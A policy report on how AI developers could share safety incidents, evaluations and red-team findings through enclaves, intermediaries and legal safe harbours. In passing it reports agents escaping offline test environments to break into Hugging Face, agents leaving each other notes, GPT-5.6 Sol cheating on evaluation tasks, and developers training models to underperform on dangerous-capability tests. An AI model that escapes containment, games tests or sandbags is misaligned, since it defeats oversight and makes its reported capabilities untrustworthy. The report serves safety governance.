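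The agenda mainly argues that a few private laboratories face attacks from foreign governments that none of them can handle alone. A centre could give them information that rival laboratories can't, such as classified intelligence about who is trying to steal a model. The agenda also calls for channels that reach well beyond the laboratories, because criminals who use AI will attack hospitals and water companies too. The Forum's channel has so far been limited to its six members, though the Forum hopes to add government partners.

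A ranking by some 20 experts shows what well-informed people want but does not establish that a centre would work. Several of the lead authors also work for Irregular, which sells testing and auditing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from some of its recommendations. This matters more for the paper's advice on auditing than for its advice on sharing. Irregular also built the faulty test environments behind Anthropic's incidents, so it is a good example of a company that a sharing centre could include but the Forum's agreement does not cover.

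Meserole takes the opposite view on new institutions. He told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be "faster and more effective" than starting from scratch, and pointed to the Forum, the centres in other industries and developers' agreements with the government. As the Forum's director he would be likely to think so, but his argument is a good one for attacks. The Forum took about a year to agree on scope and legal protections, and a new centre would have to repeat much of that work. The argument is weaker for incidents inside the laboratories, since the existing channels don't appear to have carried a useful warning before July.

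### A secretariat or connectors

Six companies probably need a trusted secretariat more than they need connectors, the software that checks identities and negotiates contracts. The Forum's members already know each other and have agreed on the terms, so connectors would save them little work. A secretariat would be more useful at this scale because its staff can remove a company's name from a report, notice that two members have described the same flaw, and call the right person at a company that has stopped communicating.

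The Forum could also ask every member each quarter whether any model had reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be offline, and require a signed answer. If it had asked in June, someone at OpenAI would have had to check with the research teams, and might have connected the May notes with the wiki. A company could lie, but a signed "no" is much riskier than silence if the truth later comes out in court. When the same question was raised in public by accident in July, it led Anthropic to find three incidents within a day.

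Connectors would be more useful for information that computers can match without anyone reading it. For example, a list of 5,000 accounts suspected of distillation goes out of date within days, so exchanging it automatically under a standard policy would be clearly better than emailing it.

A secretariat's one serious weakness is that its members pay for it. Staff whose budget depends on six companies may be slow to accuse one of them of hiding something. Government funding, or an outside auditor with the right to inspect the secretariat's records, would make it more independent, but some members might then share less.

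### Who else should be let in

Even an excellent channel between six companies would leave out many people who need the warnings. Hugging Face, SpaceX and Cohere are not members. The Forum said in February that it would try sharing with outside companies, starting with other frontier developers.

Smaller developers are the easiest to add. They have fewer staff looking for jailbreaks, so they would receive more information than they contributed, and strict contribution rules would exclude the companies that most need help. A group that aims to prevent accidents should probably accept unequal contributions, at least for warnings that place little burden on the sender.

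Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can't repair the copies that people already have, so learning about a jailbreak after release helps them only with the next version. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, and then they don't need a jailbreak. These developers would gain more from learning about poisoned training data, or from hearing before release that a similar model had turned out to be dangerous.

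Chinese developers are the hardest case. Meserole testified that DeepSeek has been accused of distilling American models, and members are unlikely to explain their defences to a company they suspect of attacking them. Export controls may also forbid some exchanges. But an agent that escapes from a Chinese laboratory could break into Hugging Face as easily as one from San Francisco, so keeping Chinese developers ignorant of such failures makes nobody safer. They can receive general warnings without being members. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July was public, so a developer in Hangzhou could have checked its logs as quickly as Anthropic did.

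Adding members also makes leaks more likely. With the 2% yearly chance of a serious break-in used earlier, six companies that each hold a full set of jailbreaks have an 11% chance of at least one leak a year, and 20 companies have a 33% chance. It would therefore make sense to publish general warnings, send lists of attackers to a fairly large group, and keep working jailbreaks among the few developers that can use them to fix something. Six people can remember who is entitled to what, but with 20 companies in several countries, the secretariat would need a reliable way to check each company's status and attach different terms to different files. Credentials and usage policies like those in the European data spaces would then start to be worth the trouble.

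## Sharing evaluations and red-team findings without revealing models or tests

A short public warning was enough for Anthropic to find its own incidents in July 2026, but a short evaluation report is much less useful to a rival. If OpenAI announces that a model solved 60% of a set of hacking tasks, Anthropic learns something about that model but nothing about Claude. Anthropic would need the tasks themselves to test Claude, and they lose much of their value once other developers have them.

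### What a score leaves out

The same model can get very different scores on the same task, depending on how it is tested. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a test server on each independent attempt. If the testers allow fifty attempts, it has a 92% chance of getting in at least once. Both figures are correct, but a rival who saw only one could badly misjudge the model. The prompts and tools matter too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which runs joint tests with other governments' institutes, says earlier rounds showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

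If testers published everything, their questions might end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence that about half of the 31 models they examined had been trained on leaked test questions. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that such leaks inflate scores, and that the effect is greater for larger models.

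A developer may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knows the questions could train its model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them.

Some details are also information hazards. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may include the model's correct answers, which could be close to instructions for making one.

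### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. They avoided some of these difficulties by choosing models that the public could already use. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, the interface that customers' software uses, so it never had copies of the models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

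OpenAI compared the two Claude models with four of its own:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all got a perfect score of 1.000 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding made-up facts | The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more |
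| Scheming, or secretly working against instructions | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, found no serious misalignment in any model and rated o3 the most robust. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

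OpenAI warned readers not to treat its results as an exact comparison. In one test, it took conversations in which human red-teamers had made particular OpenAI models fail and replayed them word for word to Claude. Claude did well, but testers might have found weaknesses if they had spent the same time looking for them in Claude. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude's results were level with o3's only after OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automatic grader.

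The exercise is good evidence that direct competitors can test each other and publish the results. OpenAI also found it useful to see its models in situations it had not focused on, such as whistleblowing. But the companies took only a limited risk, because their customers could have run similar tests, though without the relaxed safeguards, and the exercise did not cover unreleased models of the kind that later broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's test questions passed through Anthropic's servers, and OpenAI published several of them in its report, where anyone can train models on them.

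### Outside testers and private questions

Developers are more willing to show an unreleased model to an outside tester than to a rival. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning. METR acted as a trusted intermediary, since it could study all four companies' models without showing any company's models to the others.

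METR also states in its report that, except where noted, the companies had no further redacted information that was important to its conclusions. Other intermediaries could make the same kind of statement. Readers still can't see what is missing, but METR has staked its reputation on the claim that it isn't important to the conclusions.

A company can also influence what an intermediary publishes. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Developers can also refuse access altogether. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to people who had spoken to the *Financial Times*.

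An outside body can also write its own questions and keep them private. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, holds a reserve of AILuminate safety test prompts that no model had processed before 2026. But the owner of a private test eventually has to run it on somebody's model. If the owner uses the developer's API, the questions reach the developer's servers in plain text.

The developer can promise not to record the test questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, Google DeepMind, 2026) says that such promises, backed by contracts, have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. Trask, Messing and colleagues worry more about accidents, because a company can sign the contract in good faith and still let the questions end up in a later training run.

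Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking their quality, and it doesn't stop a developer from entering many versions of a model and publicising the best result. One developer tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published the top scorer. If 27 equally good versions had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would score about 20 points above the average. The owner of a private test therefore needs to limit the number of attempts or publish all the scores.

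### Running a secret test on a secret model

An outside tester normally has to show its questions to the developer, or the developer has to hand over its model. Secure hardware is supposed to avoid both by running the test inside an enclave, the kind of isolated area in a processor that attestation relies on.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic. The pilot, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, used GPT-2, an old and freely available model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of UK AISI's secret questions. Drafting, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The pilot showed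 that the process worked, but neither side had a secret at stake.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test involving real secrets. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts from the AILuminate reserve on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Google sells the model but keeps its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

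Trask, Messing and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running and compares this with the fingerprint it expects. If they differ, it sends nothing.
3. The developer uploads the model's weights and the code that runs the model. The tester uploads the prompts and any code for analysing the answers. Both use encrypted connections.
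4. Each party reads the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
5. Once both parties approve, the enclave puts the prompts to the model.
6. The enclave sends the results to whichever party the two have agreed on, and then shuts down. Shutting down destroys the key that encrypted its memory.

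OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind never saw the prompts or answers and that the testers never saw the model's weights. Only AVERI could decrypt the prompts and answers, and its staff graded them.

Evaluating a model without revealing the model or the tests protects both sides better than the EU's secure environments for health data, where a public body handles everybody's records. It is also a stronger form of usage control than a deletion clause, because the developer never receives anything it would have to delete.

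### What can still leak

Step 4 didn't fully work in the Gemini test. Google's model depends on proprietary functions that aren't on any approved list, and the team decided that replacing them would take too much engineering. AVERI knew about this and accepted it, so it had to trust that the code it couldn't inspect would not copy its prompts.

AVERI also had to trust Google as the cloud provider. An enclave is supposed to keep data private unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude. The Gemini test had to keep the prompts hidden from Google, yet it ran on Google's own cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Outsiders also could not independently rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint. Trask, Messing and colleagues disclose these weaknesses and plan to work on them.

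Running the test on a competitor's cloud would remove part of the problem. If Gemini were tested on Microsoft's cloud, which the 2024 pilot used, Google would have to send the model's weights to a machine Microsoft owns. Google's willingness to do so would be a good measure of how far it trusts enclaves.

The choice of hardware can also reveal something about a model. Google didn't disclose the size of Flash-Lite, but the test used a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. If the chip held the whole model and each parameter takes up two bytes, the model has at most 40 billion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would need 2,000 gigabytes, or at least 25 such chips. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that in large clusters, the timing of messages between chips could also reveal how the model works.

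Computing overhead is probably not the main obstacle. Both OpenMined papers put the slowdown from the enclave at less than 5%, though they took this figure from earlier work and did not measure it on Gemini. They found that lawyers negotiating agreements and engineers reviewing code took longer than the computation. For a developer that wants to test a new model every week, those delays will be a bigger problem than a 5% slowdown.

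The model in the enclave may not be the one that customers use, since a developer could upload a better-behaved version. Checking the fingerprint of the enclave's software wouldn't expose the swap unless somebody also compared the model's weights with those in the commercial product. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes building this check into the chips that developers use, so that a tester could confirm it was testing the right model without learning how the model works.

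The more an enclave hides, the harder it is to notice mistakes. AVERI's staff could read Gemini's answers, so they could spot a question that the model had misinterpreted. Nobody could have done that if the enclave had graded the answers and released only a total score. In 2025, OpenAI's automatic grader made errors that affected a comparison with Claude, and OpenAI could correct for them because its staff had the answers. A total score alone may be enough for a developer to see that something deserves a closer look, but it would be a weak basis for deciding to release a model.

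Trask, Messing and colleagues published no scores, so their paper is evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety. All the organisations involved in the test also helped write the paper. One co-author, AVERI's Miles Brundage, led the 2020 paper that proposed a neutral third party for incident reports.

### Sharing only the jailbreaks that work

Enclaves could also help developers share red-team findings, although the 2026 tests did not try this. Suppose OpenAI has collected 500 working jailbreaks and wants to warn the five other members of the Frontier Model Forum. Under the Forum's sharing agreement, it can send them the whole collection, but each company would then hold all 500 jailbreaks, including many that may not work on its own models.

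OpenAI could instead run the collection against each rival's model in an enclave. If 12 of the 500 worked on Claude, the enclave could release those 12 to Anthropic and keep the rest hidden. If the other four companies had similar results, 60 copies would exist outside OpenAI. Anthropic's engineers would still have to read their 12 to fix the weaknesses.

If the enclave sent the result to OpenAI first, OpenAI would have a list of 12 proven attacks on a competitor's product. The software from the Gemini test lets the parties send results to only one of them, so Anthropic could insist that only it receives them. An automatic grader would then have to decide which attacks had succeeded, and OpenAI would never find out whether its warning had been useful.

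A government tester can do something similar without special hardware. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses in their safeguards. If an attack worked on one company's model, a body that tests both companies' models could try it on the other's and tell the second company about it without naming the first. It would need the first company's permission, or at least a contract that allowed this.

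### A common record for results

Developers who are willing to exchange results still have to describe them in the same way. Carmakers and suppliers can combine their records in Catena-X partly because they use standard fault codes and data formats. AI evaluations have no equivalent standards that every developer uses.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates what a common record would have to contain. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model can complete about half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on the tasks. eWeek (2026) reported the results both with cheating counted as failure and with it counted as success.

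| Field | Entry for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Versions tested | The final version and a "railfree" one |
| Access | API, including the model's raw written reasoning |
| Test | Time Horizon 1.1, a set of software tasks |
| Result if cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Result if cheating counts as success | More than 270 hours, beyond the range where METR considers the test reliable |
| Limits on publication | Non-disclosure agreement; OpenAI approved the text |

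The second result is more than 20 times the first. Two developers could run the same test on the same model, follow different rules on cheating, and each conclude that the other had made a mistake. A full record would need more fields, such as the number of attempts, the tools, the safeguards switched off, and who graded the answers.

OpenAI found the 2025 tests fairly easy to run but concluded that more standardisation would make later ones easier. It thought government institutes could be especially useful in this work. In the United States, NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that keep models and data private, and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards. The industry's planned standards authority also intends to write testing standards. If these bodies don't coordinate, developers may face several incompatible formats.

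A common record can give different readers different amounts of detail, and the Frontier Model Forum has proposed reporting tiers that would do this for biological tests. A developer might, for example, tell the public what kind of test it ran and whether the model crossed a danger threshold. Other developers might also get the score, the method and the number of attempts, while only a few biosecurity specialists would see the questions and answers.

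Tiers like these would fit a data space well, since a connector could check a reader's credential and offer the matching version of the record. They would do less to protect commercial secrets, because a rival could learn even from the public version that an unreleased model had crossed the threshold. Each version should also include a statement like METR's on whether the missing details would change the conclusions, because without one a developer could restrict embarrassing findings to the top tier by calling them dangerous.

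### Who may send results out

Formats and enclaves don't determine which employees may talk to outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026, and the company and the researchers disagree about why.

OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a later statement in which the company said an investigation found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several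 violations, but it did not say what they were or link them to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, he made every effort to follow the policies of the time, but OpenAI was developing its policies for such an investigation as it went along.

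Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable, meaning people can follow what a model is doing and why. According to the letter, he had support from senior staff, consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Wang's case is different. She says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information.

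The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The researchers' account is more detailed, but they are describing their own conduct, and the letter doesn't reproduce the messages to METR. OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss its employees in public, but without details, outsiders can't judge whether the violations were serious.

The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear, which matters to anyone designing a sharing scheme. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers ask it to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If people as close to the work as Korbak and Balesni could misunderstand the rules, other employees probably could too. If the rules were clear, OpenAI could reassure its remaining staff by publishing the part that covers outside evaluators.

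The letter says the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, a cautious engineer may now wait for written permission before telling METR about a strange result. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Staff and evaluators would then talk every day, and a lawyer could not approve each conversation in advance.

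The credentials that European data spaces use mostly identify companies, so they would not have told METR whether Korbak had permission to send a particular file. An association of AI developers could ask each member to name the employees who may share results and list the kinds of information they can send without further approval. A connector could then accept files only from those employees and record who had approved each one. The record would help a company trace a leak and help an employee prove that they had permission.

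Such a system could also make it easier for a company to block bad news, particularly if its communications staff have to approve each file, as they did with METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. It would be safer to give that decision to the head of safety, with a deadline of a day or two, and to let the outside evaluator publish how many requests the company refused.

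## Competition law, subpoenas and liability when rivals share safety data

An engineer who has permission to send a safety finding to a rival can still get both companies into legal trouble. Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, and a regulator or jury may later see a report that one company wrote to help another.

### Why authorities distrust exchanges between rivals

Suppose two developers are each preparing a new model. Neither knows when the other will launch, so both hurry and keep prices low in case the other launches first. If they tell each other that they will release nothing before June, both have less reason to hurry or keep prices low, even if they never agree to anything. Customers then wait longer and probably pay more.

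Exchanging data can also help companies maintain an illegal agreement by letting each one check that the others are keeping to it. But customers gain if a developer repairs a safeguard after a rival's warning. Authorities therefore examine what the companies exchange instead of treating every exchange as a conspiracy.

### The European tests

The European Commission rewrote its advice on information exchange in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which took effect that July (HSF Kramer, *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange*, 2023). The guidelines interpret Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty, which prohibits companies from coordinating in ways that restrict competition. Companies that break this rule can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

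The competition law risk of sharing information depends largely on whether it is commercially sensitive. Bird & Bird's *Information exchange* equates sensitivity with usefulness to competitors. Future prices and quantities are especially risky. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules* (2023) lists other considerations, including the age of the data and whether it describes individual companies or only a group. Information that every competitor and customer can get equally easily is usually harmless. The Commission set no age at which data becomes safe. A six-month-old training plan may still be useful to a rival if the model it describes is months from launch, even though a price that old may be useless.

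Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Horizontal Guidelines* reports that members of a data pool should see only their own data and the combined figures for the others. Companies that have to exchange sensitive data can use a trustee or a "clean team", a small group of employees who keep the information from their colleagues. Van Bael & Bellis (2023) found that the guidelines give little advice on clean teams, and noted that team members apparently have to stay out of commercial work. That would be awkward for an AI developer, whose safety engineers may help decide whether a model is ready to sell.

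An exchange through an intermediary that forwards everything can still be unlawful, because the guidelines also cover indirect exchanges. One-way disclosure can also create legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *When talking things through is the problem, not the solution* (2024) advises a company that receives a rival's sensitive information to distance itself explicitly from the disclosure. A connector could help by rejecting any incident report with an entry under "release date" before anyone opens it.

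A legal duty to report incidents wouldn't remove these limits. Companies should exchange only what the duty requires, so a developer that must send a full report to the EU's AI Office can't assume it may send the same report to its rivals.

### The American position

American courts mostly judge information exchanges by the "rule of reason", weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) once gave companies more specific guidance. Under a policy written for healthcare but used more widely, they would normally not challenge an exchange if a third party ran it, the data was more than three months old, and each statistic covered at least five firms, none accounting for more than 25% of it. Both agencies withdrew the policy in 2023.

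In December 2024 the US antitrust agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* says that they told businesses to consult the statutes and case law, and that on 23 February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacement guidance.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law, and bars lawsuits over the sharing itself. Congress let the Act lapse in October 2025 and revived it temporarily the next month. In July 2026, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) still said that existing laws allow sharing information about cyber threats. The Act would probably suit evidence like the OpenAI server name that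 Hugging Face found while investigating its break-in. It suits evidence that a developer's own agents are leaving each other notes less well, at least if the agents have not yet attacked anyone.

Lawyers and companies disagree about how much the uncertainty matters. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the main harm is that some collaborations never happen. It cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may limit joint work on unreleased models, which OpenAI and Anthropic left out of their 2025 tests. But the two companies also had obvious commercial reasons to keep those models to themselves. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic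 and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

The Frontier Model Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025, so the law hasn't stopped all sharing. It may still make lawyers slow to approve a report on something new. A developer can reduce the legal uncertainty by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed plan.

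### What the German authority decided about Catena-X

Catena-X's founders consulted Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, before launching the project. In May 2022 the authority said it had no objections to the planned launch, according to Hogan Lovells (2022), the law firm that advised the companies. The authority had focused on standard-setting and joint research, and thought such projects could increase competition in cloud services.

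That was 17 months before Catena-X went live, so the authority can't have assessed the exchanges that now take place there. Such statements may also be provisional. In *No competition law concerns regarding automotive industry cooperation*, which covers a separate project on car wiring, the Bundeskartellamt says it will not object to some parts "for the time being". It doesn't appear to have published a separate assessment of Cofinity-X. ZF's *With the foundation of the joint venture Cofinity-X* (2023) lists BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen among the venture's ten founders.

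Catena-X's one-up/one-down rule lowers the risk because production plans and similar details mostly stay between buyers and sellers, who need them to do business. Some risk remains when two carmakers share a supplier, because the supplier could pass one carmaker's plans to the other.

AI developers would be warning direct competitors, so they have to make an exchange safe by changing what the report contains rather than by choosing who receives it.

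A more recent German case is closer to AI developers' situation. During a chip shortage in October 2025, the car industry's association planned a platform to help companies find chips. Chambers' *Nexperia crisis breeds creativity* explains that companies could list their surplus anonymously. The Bundeskartellamt decided that the platform's design made an antitrust investigation unnecessary, according to MLex's *Germany's car industry can coordinate chip supplies, says Bundeskartellamt* (2025). AI developers could similarly describe failures anonymously, though anonymity is harder to keep among so few companies.

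### An incident report, field by field

Suppose a developer lets a bank try an unreleased model. An agent that is supposed to work offline finds a way to send files out through an internal software service. The developer fills in six fields:

| Field | Full report | Competitively sensitive? | What rivals could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure type | Agent reached the internet through an internal service | Usually not | The same description, immediately |
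| Fix | Block the service's outside connections and change the rewards used in training | The block, no; the training change, possibly | The block in full, the training change in general terms |
| Model name | An unannounced model | Yes | "A model in development"; the name after launch |
| Release date | 10 March 2027 | Yes, highly | Nothing before the public announcement |
| Compute used | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Usually nothing; perhaps a broad range later |
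| Customer affected | A named bank | Yes | "A financial company", or no description |

These are judgements about likely risk, and a lawyer might change some of them. Another developer can check its own systems using only the failure type and the block. Neither shows when the sender will launch, what it will charge or which customers it is trying to win.

A rival could use the compute figure to estimate what the training run cost. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, the run would take about 347 million chip-hours and cost roughly $700 million. From that estimate, the rival could guess what the developer needs to charge.

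An average of several developers' figures can still reveal a change in one developer's figure. Suppose an intermediary publishes the average compute for six developers, and it rises from 4 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶. Their total has risen by 6 × 10²⁶. If only one of them has finished a new training run in the meantime, its rivals can work out that the run used 6 × 10²⁶ more compute than its last. It would be safer to publish less often and to give wide ranges instead of exact averages.

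The developer could withhold the model name and release date until launch, when they stop being secret. But a warning about an escaping agent can't wait until March, so the developer could send the failure type and the block now and add the name later. The compute figure might stay sensitive well after launch, because rivals could also use it to learn about the developer's next model.

A trusted intermediary could keep the full report, compare it with others and contact the bank if necessary. Before sharing anything with rivals, it would have to remove the sensitive fields and check the free text, because a phrase like "a flaw in the model we are launching in March" reveals the launch date even if the date field is empty.

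### When sharing becomes coordination

Even after developers share a carefully edited report, they can create a competition problem by agreeing on how to respond to it. Each developer can decide for itself to delay a launch until it has fixed the reported flaw, but if they agree that nobody will launch until everyone has fixed it, they limit what customers can buy.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the case relies largely on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and public responses from the other companies' leaders on the same day. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their allegation of an agreement is unproven,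 but if public statements can prompt a lawsuit, private messages about launch dates would be much riskier.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026), a bill from July 2026, would protect both kinds of cooperation. It would create an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about serious AI security risks. These risks include AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor or contain it, so the exemption could cover information about the agent in the example. Companies could also agree to delay a model if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed limits.

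A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security purposes. A recipient would also need reasonable internal controls against other uses. A data space's usage policies and logs would help a recipient prove what it did with a report. The exemption for information doesn't permit exchanges of cost data, which is another reason to leave out the compute figure.

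The House version would give companies less certainty. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would remove the protection if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. Under the Senate bill, companies would also lose protection if they failed to prove their purpose, but otherwise the government would have to show that their actions were likely to increase AI security risks overall. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that earlier in 2026 senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, but Claims Journal described the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year as slim.

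Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for coordinated slowdowns, though many wanted official guidance. One cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids endangered public safety. The ruling weakens the case for companies that want to limit competition in the name of safety, but it is less of a threat to companies that exchange a description of a flaw and keep competing.

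Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a US state can authorise AI companies to coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. Under Supreme Court precedent, the state would generally have to adopt a clear policy of allowing this and actively supervise the companies.

### Who can demand the reports

Permission to share a report doesn't keep it confidential. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*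 (Curi, 2026).

The FTC is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, which an antitrust exemption wouldn't cover. If a company advertised a model as safe while an internal report described the model escaping its test environment, investigators could use the report as evidence that the advertisement was misleading. The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the White House task force that wants companies to report incidents immediately. A developer's lawyer may reasonably wonder whether a frank report to the task force would help the FTC's investigation.

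Sharing a report also increases the number of organisations that can be subpoenaed for it. If a developer sends one to the Frontier Model Forum and five rivals, seven organisations hold a copy. The FTC planned to send demands to other AI organisations too, though Curi doesn't name them. A confidentiality contract can require a recipient to warn the developer before handing over a report, but it can't let the recipient ignore a valid subpoena. The recipient may also see little reason to spend money contesting a demand for a report that would embarrass another company.

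Plaintiffs can also seek relevant documents, including from companies they aren't suing. On the day of the FTC's demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users about its chatbot's safety. In a case like that, the plaintiffs could ask a rival for any warnings OpenAI had sent it.

Some fields in an incident report create more risk in court than others. American federal evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove that a company was negligent, so describing the fix may be less risky than describing warnings the company ignored. A developer should also keep its lawyers' advice out of the report, because sharing that advice with a rival could forfeit the right to keep it confidential. That right doesn't cover the underlying facts, even if a lawyer wrote them down.

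### Trade secrets and safe harbours

Under trade-secret law, a developer can sue a rival that misuses a secret training method described in a report, but only if the developer took reasonable steps to keep the method secret. The developer should therefore share the method only under a confidentiality agreement. In a lawsuit, a judge can let only certain lawyers and experts see sensitive pages. But a company normally can't withhold a relevant document just because it contains a trade secret, and being embarrassing doesn't make an incident a trade secret.

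American law also protects people who report suspected lawbreaking by disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. That protection wouldn't ordinarily cover an engineer who sent the same information to METR, which is not a government body.

A safe harbour can protect companies more fully, but only against the risk lawmakers write into it. Schiff and Banks would keep notices to the Justice Department about coordinated delays out of public view, but they wouldn't protect companies' incident reports to one another from subpoena.

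A 2005 US healthcare law is a stronger model. It lets hospitals send analyses of their mistakes to approved patient safety organisations, and courts generally can't force disclosure of those analyses. The patient's medical record remains available. A similar law for AI could protect a developer's candid analysis while leaving the original logs open to investigators.

| Protection | Antitrust claim | Subpoena for the report | Victim's lawsuit |
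|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | No protection | May require advance warning | No protection |
| Trade-secret law | No protection | A court may limit who reads it | No protection |
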